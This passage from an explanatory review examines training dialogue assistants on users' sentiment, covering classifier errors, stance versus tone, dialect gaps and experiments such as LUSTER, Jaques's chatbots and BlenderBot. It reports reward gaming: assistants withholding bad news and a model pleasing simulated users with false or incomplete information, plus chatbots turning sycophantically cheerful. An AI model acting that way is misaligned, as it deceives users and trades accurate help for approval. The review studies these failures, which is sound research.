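| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
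| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |

When a few words separated "wouldn't say" from "great", the commercial services misclassified the sentence almost every time. The correct label for these sentences is "negative", so each error would turn a reward of −1 into 0 or +1. The services made fewer errors, but still many, on sentences that mix an old opinion with a new one, or someone else's opinion with the speaker's own. The remark "I used to love this assistant, but now I do the bookings myself" mixes old and new opinions in the same way.

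The last row is relevant to remarks that express no opinion. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a research model's answer as neutral if it gave a probability between one third and two thirds that the sentence was positive. BERT and RoBERTa seldom gave a probability in that range, presumably because their training data had no neutral examples. If they were used to assign rewards, they would treat a remark like "The clinic is on Mill Street" as approval or disapproval.

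Irrelevant details also changed the classifiers' predictions. When Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one place name in a tweet with another, the prediction changed in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the model. Users of a booking assistant often mention places, so the same praise could receive a different reward depending on which town it mentions.

These failure rates come from sentences written to expose a weakness, so even a rate of 100% does not show how often users phrase a complaint that way. The services have also had years to improve. Later tests suggest that negation remained a problem, at least for smaller models. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested two sentiment classifiers that correctly labelled 92.4% and 91.0% of SST-2's validation sentences, and found negation templates on which both had low accuracy.

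*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested base versions of larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, which had not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The test compared how strongly each model favoured right and wrong answers to a prompt. In one version, accuracy was between 88.7% and 96.6% on positive prompts, but only 52.8% to 64.2% on negated ones. The prompts did not test sentiment, so the result is only a reason for caution and not an estimate of how often a current assistant would mislabel "not great".

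Sentiment classifiers have been tested less directly on comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues tested models on comparisons in a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT failed on 69.4% of pairs like "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?", and RoBERTa failed on all of them. Comparisons in feedback are also difficult because the system must identify what is being praised, as with "Top left would have been better" in Sumers and colleagues' experiment.

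### Tone and position

Political scientists met this problem when they used sentiment scores to measure opinion. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe point out that these scores can capture a document's overall tone, but researchers often want the writer's *stance*, or position on a particular target. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how a person would respond to a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotion. For example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" has positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump.

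When a user gives feedback, the proposition is roughly "the assistant did this job well". The user's stance on that proposition is close to the intended verdict, and the sentiment of the remark is only a clue to that verdict.

Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, measured how well a tweet's sentiment indicates its stance. They used about 4,000 tweets on topics such as climate change and abortion, and collected 6,324 replies on topics such as immigration. Five annotators judged the sentiment and stance of the replies with the parent tweet in view, and the majority judgment became the label. Of the tweets that supported their target, more than 56% in the first collection and 54% in the second were negative in sentiment. A typical example calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat, which is negative in tone but supports the view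 that climate change is a concern. Among tweets on LGBTQ topics, 30% were negative, but only 7% expressed opposition.

People assigned both labels, so classifier error did not cause the gap. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would have given more than half of the supporters a reward of −1. That share is probably higher than it would be for feedback, because supporters of a controversial cause spend much of their time attacking the other side. Users of an assistant have less to attack, though they do complain about clinics and phone queues.

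The same confusion can occur in a conversation that goes well. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, note that a user's sentiment may dip because of the situation, such as a fully booked restaurant. If the assistant correctly reports that the restaurant is full and the user answers "Oh no, that's awful", a reward based on sentiment penalizes a correct answer. An assistant could avoid the penalty by withholding bad news.

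A developer who asks a language model whether the user was satisfied is asking it to infer the user's stance, which can be hard. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out that a stance classifier often needs information that the text does not contain. For example, it should infer from "Romney will be a terrible president" that the writer probably favours Obama, whom the text never mentions. Similarly, a classifier can infer what the user thinks of the new version from "The old version was better at this" only if it knows which version the user is talking to.

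### Short replies and polite complaints

Much feedback is only a word or two long. CheckList included questions with one-word answers, such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." The five models failed on 54.8% to 96.8% of those ending in "no" and 3.0% to 57.6% of those ending in "yes". These tests included the question in the text. A pipeline that scores only a user's reply to an assistant leaves out the question, which is in the assistant's message.

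"No" is a complaint after "Did I get the day right?", but after "Does anything need changing?" it suggests that the user is satisfied. A classifier that sees only the reply must give both the same label, however good it is, so it needs the preceding question or has to abstain. Length also matters for ordinary opinions. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) found that models generally did better on longer reviews, which give them more context.

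Indirect complaints are nearly absent from the sarcasm tests. Abu Farha and colleagues had a trained annotator label the English sarcastic texts with one or more types of sarcasm. The 200 in the test set included only one understatement and 11 rhetorical questions, so a system could misclassify all of these with little effect on its score. Yet understatement is an ordinary way of complaining politely, as in "That's not quite the Friday I had in mind."

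None of these benchmarks has a separate category for polite refusals, so they give no error rate for remarks like "Thank you, you're very kind, but I'll book it myself". In a simulation with known outcomes, a large model misread sarcastic and polite reactions that it had written itself. Reviews provide some indirect evidence, because polite criticism tends to be mild and mild opinions are harder to classify. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to separate positive from negative Google reviews. Its average F-score was 0.96 when the reviews had one or five stars and 0.79 when they had two or four.

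### Differences between users

Srirag and colleagues did this as part of a larger test of Australian, Indian and British English. They gathered Google reviews and Reddit comments, had native speakers of each variety label them, and fine-tuned nine language models on each variety. These are the average F-scores:

| Test | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
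| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The models did worst on Indian English in all three tests, even though they had trained on it. When a second person relabelled a sample, agreement on sentiment, corrected for chance, was 0.65 for Indian English and 0.61 for Australian English, so unclear labels are not an obvious explanation. The length of the texts may explain some of the gap. The Indian reviews averaged 44 words and the Australian ones 64. The Indian Reddit comments were also shorter, and some mixed English with another language. The choice of model also made a large difference, with Mistral averaging 0.91 on the Google reviews across the three varieties and Qwen 0.45.

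Wider tests have found similar gaps on other tasks. *DIALECTBENCH* (2024) compared 281 language varieties across ten kinds of text task and found that systems did worse on non-standard varieties than on standard ones. *Trans-EnV* rewrote six general benchmarks in 38 varieties of English, which lowered the accuracy of seven large language models by up to 46.3%. Those benchmarks test much more than sentiment, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often a classifier would mislabel feedback.

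*The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) found that human readers' age, gender, country or native language could also influence whether they recognised a writer's sarcasm. Extra context removed this influence for tweets by American men aged 25 to 34, but only reduced it for tweets by British women of the same age. A developer who hires annotators from one country to check the labels may therefore miss some errors that affect users elsewhere.

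Unequal error rates give some users more influence over training than others. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about what "next Friday" means, so that either interpretation pleases one group and annoys the other, and both are equally annoyed when the assistant gets the day wrong. The classifier mislabels 10% of the first group's approvals and complaints and 30% of the second group's. By the formula for symmetric errors, the first group's approvals and complaints produce average rewards of +0.8 and −0.8, while the second group's produce +0.4 and −0.4. The first group's interpretation therefore earns an average of (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = +0.2 and the second's earns −0.2, so the assistant learns to favor the group whose remarks the classifier labels more accurately.

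### From posts and reviews to feedback

Fellows and colleagues observe that sentiment analysis works better when the classifier has trained on texts from the same domain, and that it often does not generalise to the open range of subjects in a dialogue. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) similarly notes that many sarcasm test sets come from social media and may not represent sarcasm elsewhere. Classifiers could therefore make more or fewer errors on feedback than on these tests. A remark such as "Wrong day again" is easier to interpret than a political joke, but it gives the classifier much less text to work with than a review does.

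The test sets also contain a different mix of texts from real chat logs. Most of the sarcasm collections that Yang and colleagues used are about half sarcastic, which is unlikely to be true of remarks to a booking assistant. Srirag and colleagues discarded texts with no apparent polarity, which suits a test with two labels but leaves out texts comparable to remarks that give no verdict, such as new requests. Measuring accuracy on real chat logs requires annotating those logs.

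Tweets and restaurant reviews are also not responses to an assistant's actions. A benchmark of such texts can measure how often a classifier mistakes complaints for praise, but not whether this happens more often after a charming apology than after a curt one. In the comparison of the two booking assistants, that difference led training to prefer the worse one. To measure it, a researcher needs to know what the system did, what the person said about it and what the person meant.

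## Experiments with human teachers

In the shape-collecting laboratory game of Sumers and colleagues, the researchers could record what the learner did and what the teacher said about it. They also knew what the teacher wanted, because they had assigned it in advance. Their work predates today's language models and relied on VADER's word list, but it shows how much a program can learn from sentiment scores once each score has a target.

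### The teaching game

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people online and paired them as teachers and learners. Each pair played ten rounds. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen with 20 objects, five in each corner. That was only enough time to reach one corner. Only the teacher could see the objects' values, which ranged from −10 to +10 points. In one version, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers used 36 such codes to give teachers different "preferences". After each round, the teacher could type as much as they liked before the pair moved on to a new layout.

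The teachers' remarks took three forms, which differ in what the sentiment applies to.

| Form | Example | Share of rounds | What the sentiment applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% | Everything the learner just collected |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 34% | The objects named |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The objects in the place named |

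The shares add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. They are also approximate because a program sorted the remarks. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to plain praise and criticism as the learner improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to descriptions.

A pipeline that applies every label to the learner's last action treats all feedback as evaluative. Here, 37% of rounds contained no evaluative remark, and descriptions were most common at the start, when the learner had learned the least.

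### From a message to a set of values

The simplest of the three artificial learners, the "literal" model, handled a message in four steps.

1. It split the message at punctuation marks and treated each piece as a separate remark.
2. It scored each piece with VADER and multiplied the result by 30, which gave a number between −30 and +30.
3. It found the target. A small classifier, trained on 685 hand-labelled remarks from pilot games, decided which form the remark took. Hand-written word patterns then picked out corners ("top left") or objects, with synonyms such as "pink" and "magenta".
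4. It adjusted its estimates of what the objects were worth so that they would explain the score.

The last step is a Bayesian linear regression, which starts from a guess about each value and shifts it as evidence comes in. The model is

sentiment = f·w + noise

where w is the list of unknown values, one for each kind of object, and f is a list of the same length giving the share of the remark that concerns each kind. The shares add up to one, so f·w is the average value of the things the teacher was talking about.

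Before any feedback, the model guessed that each value was 0, with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points). It took the noise in a remark to have a variance of 0.5. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scored +13 and concerned one kind of object, so the new estimate is

13 × 25 / (25 + 0.5) ≈ 12.7

and the variance falls from 25 to about 0.49. The estimate is above 10, the highest value in the game, because Sumers and colleagues chose the multiplier of 30 by trying out different settings. This does little harm, since the robot mainly needs to know which objects to collect and which to prefer.

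With so little noise assumed, a single remark moves the estimate almost all the way to that remark's score, so one misread remark causes a large error at first. If VADER mistakenly scored a second remark about the same squares at −13, the estimate would return to exactly 0. Later errors have less effect. After nine correct scores of +13 and one mistaken −13, the estimate is about 10.4, which is 13 multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2e, by which random errors shrink a reward.

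### Why the target matters

Suppose the robot has just collected a corner full of worthless yellow circles, while the top left corner held only pink squares. The teacher writes "Top left would have been better", which scored +17. If the program attaches the score to the robot's move, its estimate for yellow circles rises from 0 to about 16.7, and the robot looks for more of them in the next round. If it attaches the score to the top left corner, the estimate for pink squares rises by that amount instead.

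Evaluative remarks have broad targets, so the robot can misassign credit even when it finds the right target. If the robot collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" (+17), the update credits pink squares with about 19.8 and yellow circles with about 6.6. The circle gets credit only because the robot collected it along with the squares. Further rounds with other combinations, or a remark about yellow circles, can correct this.

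Targets were unusually easy to find in the game because teachers used predictable words for its four corners and few colours and shapes. A booking assistant would have to recognise that "The old version was better at this" is about an earlier release, and that "I dread ringing that awful clinic" is about the clinic. No short word list covers everything that users might mention. Sumers and colleagues also did not test a version that credited every remark to the learner's last move, so their results don't show how many points the target-finding step added.

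### What teachers leave unsaid

Teachers often typed just "top left" or "pink circles". VADER scores such remarks as neutral, and the literal model learned next to nothing from them, although the teacher was plainly recommending something. A second learner, the "pragmatic" model, therefore made two additional assumptions about how people talk:

- It counted a neutral remark as +15.
- It assumed that teachers mention what is important, so after each remark it marked down all the objects that the teacher had not mentioned, using a score of −30.

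The third learner was a small neural network trained on the recorded games. It predicted the objects' values directly from the teacher's words and the learner's choices, without using sentiment scores.

Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 new participants with the three programs. They also replayed teachers' messages from the original games to the programs, so these remarks were about somebody else's moves. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

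| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic model | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic model beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points across live and replayed games, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The difference between the literal model and the network could easily be due to chance. The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptive feedback. In a separate test using only descriptive remarks from many teachers, the pragmatic model scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6.

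The human learners' 44.3 is not a clean benchmark, so the results don't establish that sentiment plus a target is nearly as good as a human learner. The human learners saw their score after every round, which gave them information about the objects' values that the programs never received. But they also had to steer the robot against the clock, while the programs only had to choose the best combination of objects according to their estimates.

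It is also unclear which of the two assumptions produced the gain, because the experiment did not test them separately. The neutral-as-positive rule may not work elsewhere. It gives "pink circles" a higher score than the explicit praise of the light-blue squares, which is reasonable when a teacher's only job is to tell the learner what to collect. But if a user answers a booking with "OK, and what about Tuesday?", counting that as +15 would reward a booking the user has not judged.

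The other assumption, that people mention what matters, conflicts with an earlier experiment. Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, asked five people to explain the video game Mario Bros. to someone who knew nothing about it. Falling into chasms was the leading cause of death in the game, but nobody gave advice about chasms in their free explanations. All five did when they later filled in a form listing the game's objects. A program that lowered its rating of whatever the teachers left out would have treated chasms as unimportant.

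### Advice and warnings

Krening and colleagues used sentiment to sort instructions into advice and warnings rather than to produce rewards. Participants gave the instructions before the program started to play. The program would then try any action mentioned in a positive or neutral sentence and avoid any mentioned in a negative one. The classifier was a Stanford neural network trained on film reviews.

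The sentiment classifier labelled far too many sentences as warnings. In the free explanations, only 47% of the sentences it labelled negative were warnings. When the researchers asked for one recommended action per object, only 16% were. One participant said, "There are holes in the ground you should jump over", which recommends an action but mentions a hazard. Mario's world is full of enemies, fireballs and killing, and words for these lowered the scores whatever the speaker was recommending. Other participants explained an action by the harm it would prevent, which also lowered the scores.

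As a remedy, the researchers split each negative sentence into clauses and relabelled it as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83% for the free explanations and from 50% to 86% for the structured ones. However, only 4 of the 44 structured sentences were warnings, so a program that labelled everything as advice would have been 91% accurate, better than the 86% achieved with the rule. The rule could also mislabel a real warning as advice. For example, "If you see an enemy, don't run into it" has one neutral clause and one negative clause, so the rule would treat it as advice to run into the enemy.

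The experiment didn't test how such errors affect learning, because Krening and colleagues trained the program on the answers from the form, where participants had matched actions to objects themselves, rather than on the sentiment filter's output. Good advice did help. After 400 attempts, the program with the best advice fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for a program without advice.

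Deliberately bad advice did little lasting damage, because the program followed each piece of advice only a set number of times and then relied on the points it earned in the game. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome, because it earned some points and so made the program less likely to look for something better. A system trained only on users' reactions has no game score to correct it.

In a later study, Krening applied sentiment analysis to live reactions. Twenty-four people without machine-learning expertise trained two programs to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a simple game. They trained one by commenting aloud on its actions, with remarks such as "That is a bad idea". Software transcribed the remarks and classified them as positive or negative. They trained the other by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". Participants found the second program less frustrating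 and more intelligent, and it finished the task in fewer steps.

Sentiment errors may have contributed to that result but cannot fully explain it. When Krening replaced the people with a simulated trainer, whose verdicts needed no classifier, the program that learned from criticism was still slower. This was true even when it received a verdict 98% of the time and the other program received directions only 20% of the time. A direction specifies the next action, whereas "bad idea" only rules one out. The two programs also used their feedback differently, since the one that received directions kept following each of them for several steps.

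### Praise, criticism and silence

The way people give approval causes problems even without a classifier. Bignold and colleagues had ten people train a program to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed. After each step, the trainer had about half a second to press one key for approval, another for disapproval, or neither. On average, 66% of a trainer's verdicts were positive, and the lowest share for any trainer was 57%.

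Scored as +1 and −1, those verdicts average about +0.32. The surplus of praise gave the car no reason to delay in this game, because every step also carried a one-point penalty, so even an approved step had a net reward of zero. Reactions to a chat assistant carry no such penalty unless the developer adds one.

Ten other people told the car which way to accelerate instead of judging what it had done, and their input was about twice as accurate as the judgments. Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing explains much of the difference. If a trainer is slow to press the key, the program applies the judgment to the car's next action, which may be the opposite of the one the trainer meant. A late "left" is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for a while. Someone typing to an assistant has time to read the reply first, but the same mismatch occurs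 when a user complains today about last week's booking.

Silence is harder to interpret than praise or criticism. Bignold and colleagues took the surplus of approval as a sign that people are more likely to comment on actions they consider correct. If so, a silent trainer is more likely to disapprove. But Knox and Stone noted that silence can also mean the program is already good enough, and both explanations may apply to the same trainer at different stages. Krening refers to a 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues that specifically examined how to interpret silence.

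In ordinary conversation, people often carry on without saying whether a reply was good. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with language models playing the part of users. The simulated users almost always gave positive feedback and frequently promised to follow the assistant's advice, while the people more often gave no explicit feedback and typically just moved on after receiving the advice. Simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for human teachers in experiments on reactions. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) reports that written feedback, converted into a single number, was a useful extra signal for an AI agent, but a language model acting as a coach wrote that feedback, so the result may not apply to feedback from people.

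### A more recent game with human speakers

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), the closest modern successor to the shape-collecting game, also used live human partners. People described abstract figures to a model that took both text and images as input. Each game showed ten figures, and the person had up to 20 turns to get the model to select the three to five correct ones. The figures were ambiguous, so one speaker might call a figure "a bat" and another might call it a lowercase "w".

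The researchers did not ask the speakers for ratings. After each round of games, they prompted the original version of the model to label each selection the model had made, based on what the speaker said next. The prompt listed clues for a negative label, such as "no", "undo" and a generally negative sentiment, and clues for a positive one, such as "good" or "yes". Moving on to the next stage also counted as positive, which treats silence about quality as approval. But a remark that sounded neutral was to lean towards negative, the reverse of the +15 rule.

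Chen and colleagues compared several ways of learning from these labels. One used rewards of +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. The most successful used only two labels and trained the model to imitate the selections labelled positive, ignoring the rest. Over six rounds, this model's share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. To check whether the speakers had just learned how to talk to the model, the researchers brought back the untrained version in the last round. It succeeded in 33% of games, about the same as at the start.

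This is much stronger evidence for learning from reactions than the earlier experiments, because success meant that the model had selected the right figures, not that the speakers sounded pleased. It also suggests that the labels need not be very accurate. The labelling model agreed with human annotators on a little over 60% of remarks, but it rarely mistook a negative reaction for a positive one. The annotators judged more than 90% of the remarks it accepted to be positive or neutral. That figure counts accepted neutral remarks as correct, so it understates false accepts if these include reactions that express no verdict.

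Including the negative labels made the results worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a negative reward discourages one selection without showing which of the many others would have been right. A three-label version, which set more remarks aside as neutral, gave slightly cleaner data but less of it, and the larger, noisier set worked better.

The game suited this method better than many assistants' tasks would. The speaker knew the right answer, saw each selection immediately and had to react to it to finish the game. Most remarks were therefore about the model's last action, and the speaker had little chance to praise a failure by mistake.

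## Dialogue systems trained on user sentiment

In the figure-naming game, Chen and colleagues could check whether the model had selected the right figures. Systems that look up buses or book hotels allow a similar check, so experimenters can see whether a system that pleased the user also completed the task. Chatbots used for amusement have no such task, so researchers have had to ask people which conversations they preferred. Results from before 2025 come from systems much weaker than today's assistants, so the differences between rewards matter more than the absolute scores.

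### A bus information system

Developers of task systems often give most of the reward at the end, for example +20 for success and −10 for failure, and charge 1 point for each turn along the way. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, replaced the flat charge with one that depended on the user's mood:

turn reward = 10 × P(positive) − P(neutral) − 5 × P(negative)

If the sentiment detector assigns 80% probability to "annoyed" and 20% to "neutral", the penalty for the turn is 4.2 points instead of 1.

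Shi and Yu's sentiment detector was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on 50 recorded conversations with a spoken bus-information service, after annotators had labelled all 517 user turns as negative (253), neutral (254) or positive (10). Few turns were positive because people seldom get excited when using an automated information service. The detector used the sound of the voice, the words, and the course of the conversation, such as how often the user had interrupted. It reached an F1 score of 0.686 with all three and 0.664 with the words alone.

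Shi and Yu trained the dialogue system on simulated users who produced no speech or text, so the sentiment detector used for the reward had to rely on interruptions, repetitions and similar events instead of words. For 36% of turns, the simulator could copy these events from real conversations that had reached a similar point. For the rest, one version of the reward used a randomly chosen real turn. Another subtracted 2.5 points for a repeated question, and a third also subtracted a point for an interruption.

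The third version completed 94.3% of its tasks, compared with 92.4% for the version with a flat per-turn penalty, and its conversations were shorter. The version with random turns reached 93.8%, about three quarters of the gain, although its sentiment was often wrong for the turn. Because positive turns were so rare, the new reward probably increased the penalty for most turns, which would encourage any system to finish sooner. Shi and Yu did not test a larger flat penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from sentiment.

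### When most users stay neutral

The shortage of positive turns is a common problem in task dialogue. In *EmoUS*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simulated user that produces an emotion with each message. They had it hold 1,000 conversations with a booking system and counted its emotions after different kinds of system behaviour. The last column below applies the usual +1, 0 and −1 conversion to their percentages.

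| What the system did | Satisfied | Neutral | Dissatisfied | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the user's request | 44.4% | 51.5% | 4.1% | +0.40 |
| Repeated the user's details to confirm them | 11.8% | 86.0% | 2.2% | +0.10 |
| Did not repeat the details | 11.6% | 71.8% | 16.6% | −0.05 |
| Asked for information the user had just given | 9.7% | 79.2% | 11.1% | −0.01 |
| Ignored the user's request | 7.9% | 27.1% | 65.0% | −0.57 |
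| Did the same thing twice in a row | 5.5% | 28.6% | 65.9% | −0.60 |

The reward clearly penalises ignoring the user but barely penalises smaller failures. Asking for information the user has just given earns −0.01, only about a tenth of a point less than confirming it properly.

Changing how reactions are converted into rewards doesn't help much. If the developer counts neutral reactions as approval, 88.9% of these needless questions count as approved. If the developer excludes neutral reactions, the rest are split almost evenly, with 47% satisfied and 53% dissatisfied.

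These results come from simulated users, not real ones. The simulator learned from annotated dialogues and predicted the sentiment in them with a macro-F1 of 0.693. Changing the weight on "neutral" makes it more or less emotional, and at a weight of 1.5 it shows no emotion. Lin and colleagues had not yet checked the simulated emotions with people, so the 79.2% illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

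### Training on sentiment and task success

The same research group then used simulated emotions to train a system called LUSTER, described in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They started from Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it to imitate about 8,400 recorded dialogues, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user.

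At each turn, LUSTER generated several replies to the same message. The program converted the simulated user's emotional reaction to each reply into a score of +1, 0 or −1, then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four replies pleases the user and the other three leave them neutral. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the pleasing reply gets about +1.73 and each neutral one about −0.58. If all four reactions are neutral, the program discards them, in effect abstaining from scoring those replies.

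A second reward estimated how much each turn contributed to completing the task. Feng and colleagues tested the two rewards separately and together, on Llama and on a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini. A task counted as a success only if the system supplied the requested information, found something that met the user's conditions and made any required booking. The sentiment score is the average over user turns, on a scale from −1 to +1.

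| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| The same, then sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| The same, then success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| The same, then both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

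When trained on the sentiment reward alone, Llama had the happiest simulated users but the lowest success rate, 5.7 points below its rate before reinforcement learning. Its replies also omitted or invented details more often, with an error rate of 2.19% compared with 1.50%. Misread remarks cannot explain this, because the program took the emotion directly from the simulator instead of using a classifier to infer it from text. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model pleased the simulated user with false or incomplete information.

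The same reward raised Phi's success by 2.3 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that models differ in how they exploit the reward, which would make it hard for a developer to predict whether training on sentiment will help.

They also conclude that the two rewards complement each other, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding sentiment to the success reward raised success by 1.1 points on Llama and 0.4 on Phi. With 3,000 simulated dialogues per system, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. On Phi, the simulated users were slightly less happy with the system trained on both rewards than with the one trained on the success reward alone.

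Feng and colleagues then paid people to complete assigned tasks with three systems and say whether they had received all the information they needed. One was EmoLoop, an older system in which only the component that chooses actions had been trained with sentiment and success rewards.

| System | Usable ratings | Reported success | Feeling afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 82.6% | 3.86 |
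| Imitation only | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

LUSTER was significantly better than EmoLoop, but Feng and colleagues report no significant difference between LUSTER and the version trained only by imitation. They did not ask people to try the version trained on sentiment alone, so its low success rate comes only from simulated users. Participants' answers measure perceived success, so they would not reflect errors that participants did not notice.

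### Early experiments with chatbots

In *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation* (2018), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a chatbot by having two copies of it talk to each other. A classifier scored the sentiment of each candidate line from −2 to +2. The reward combined this score with scores for stance and for avoiding a stalemate, and with an older reward for avoiding dull, repetitive or incoherent lines. Three judges each held 25 conversations with this chatbot and 25 with one trained on the older reward alone. Their satisfaction averaged 2.30 out of 4 with the new chatbot and 1.97 with the old one.

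This is weak evidence about user sentiment, because the classifier scored the chatbot's own lines and no user took part in training. Zhang and colleagues also did not test sentiment without the other two scores. The direction of the reward is uncertain too. The published formula multiplies sentiment by log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so a cheerful line would get a lower reward than a gloomy one. The program presumably used the opposite sign, since in a sample conversation two copies of the chatbot soon exchange compliments such as "You're the best!".

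Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, scored users' reactions. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. To measure sentiment, they used DeepMoji, a model trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis a text would contain. They gave each emoji a weight, higher for happier ones, and used the weighted sum of the predictions as the reward.

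The new chatbots learned from this fixed record and could not try out replies during training. The training objective penalized departures from the original model's language. This penalty was essential because, without it, a chatbot trained on a mixture of rewards asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length, with lines like "where did you say to me?"

Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each reward, with the penalty in place. Paid participants talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

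| Reward | Quality | Sum of the five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's message | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Length of the conversation | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Users' up and down votes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| Words typed by the user | 2.11 | 13.70 |
| Change from negative to positive sentiment | 2.02 | 13.60 |
| Laughter ("ha") from the user | 1.96 | 12.98 |
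| Similarity in meaning between message and reply | 1.93 | 12.43 |

Training on sentiment gave the best results, ahead of training on votes users cast deliberately. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that implicit signals scale better, since users seldom voted and so provided little training data. The result doesn't show that a pleasant remark is better evidence than a vote. The margins of error also overlap, with quality at 2.47 ± 0.32 for sentiment and 2.14 ± 0.38 for votes.

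According to a footnote, the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues think the rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation. All the chatbots trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive, especially the one trained to elicit laughter. When a user asked what was up, one chatbot replied, "i'm so happy that you're not alone".

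### BlenderBot and 3.1 million replies

The largest of these experiments used real conversations with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had put online. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, which first circulated in 2023, took 3.1 million of its replies and as many user messages, collected between August 2022 and January 2023. They used them as follows:

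1. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets labelled each user message negative, neutral or positive.
2. Each BlenderBot reply received a label of 1 or 0, depending on the user's next message. Under the "positive" rule, the message had to be positive and at least five words long for the reply to get a 1. The "non-negative" rule also accepted neutral messages of that length.
3. A second classifier, which served as the reward model, learned to predict this label from the conversation and the reply.
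4. In new conversations, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

Pang and colleagues introduced the five-word minimum because their classifiers struggled with very short messages. They also assumed that someone who writes so little does not want to engage. The rule avoids some guesses about short messages such as "No", but it counts them all as rejections instead of excluding them. "Thanks, that's perfect" has three words, so the reply before it gets a 0. A complaint such as "I told you that five minutes ago" is long enough, so if the classifier labels it neutral, the non-negative rule gives the reply before it a 1.

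The labels were hard to predict. On test sets with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, Pang and colleagues' reward model was right 67.0% of the time under the positive rule and 60.3% under the non-negative rule, compared with 50% for guessing. A user's next message evidently depends on much besides the quality of the last reply.

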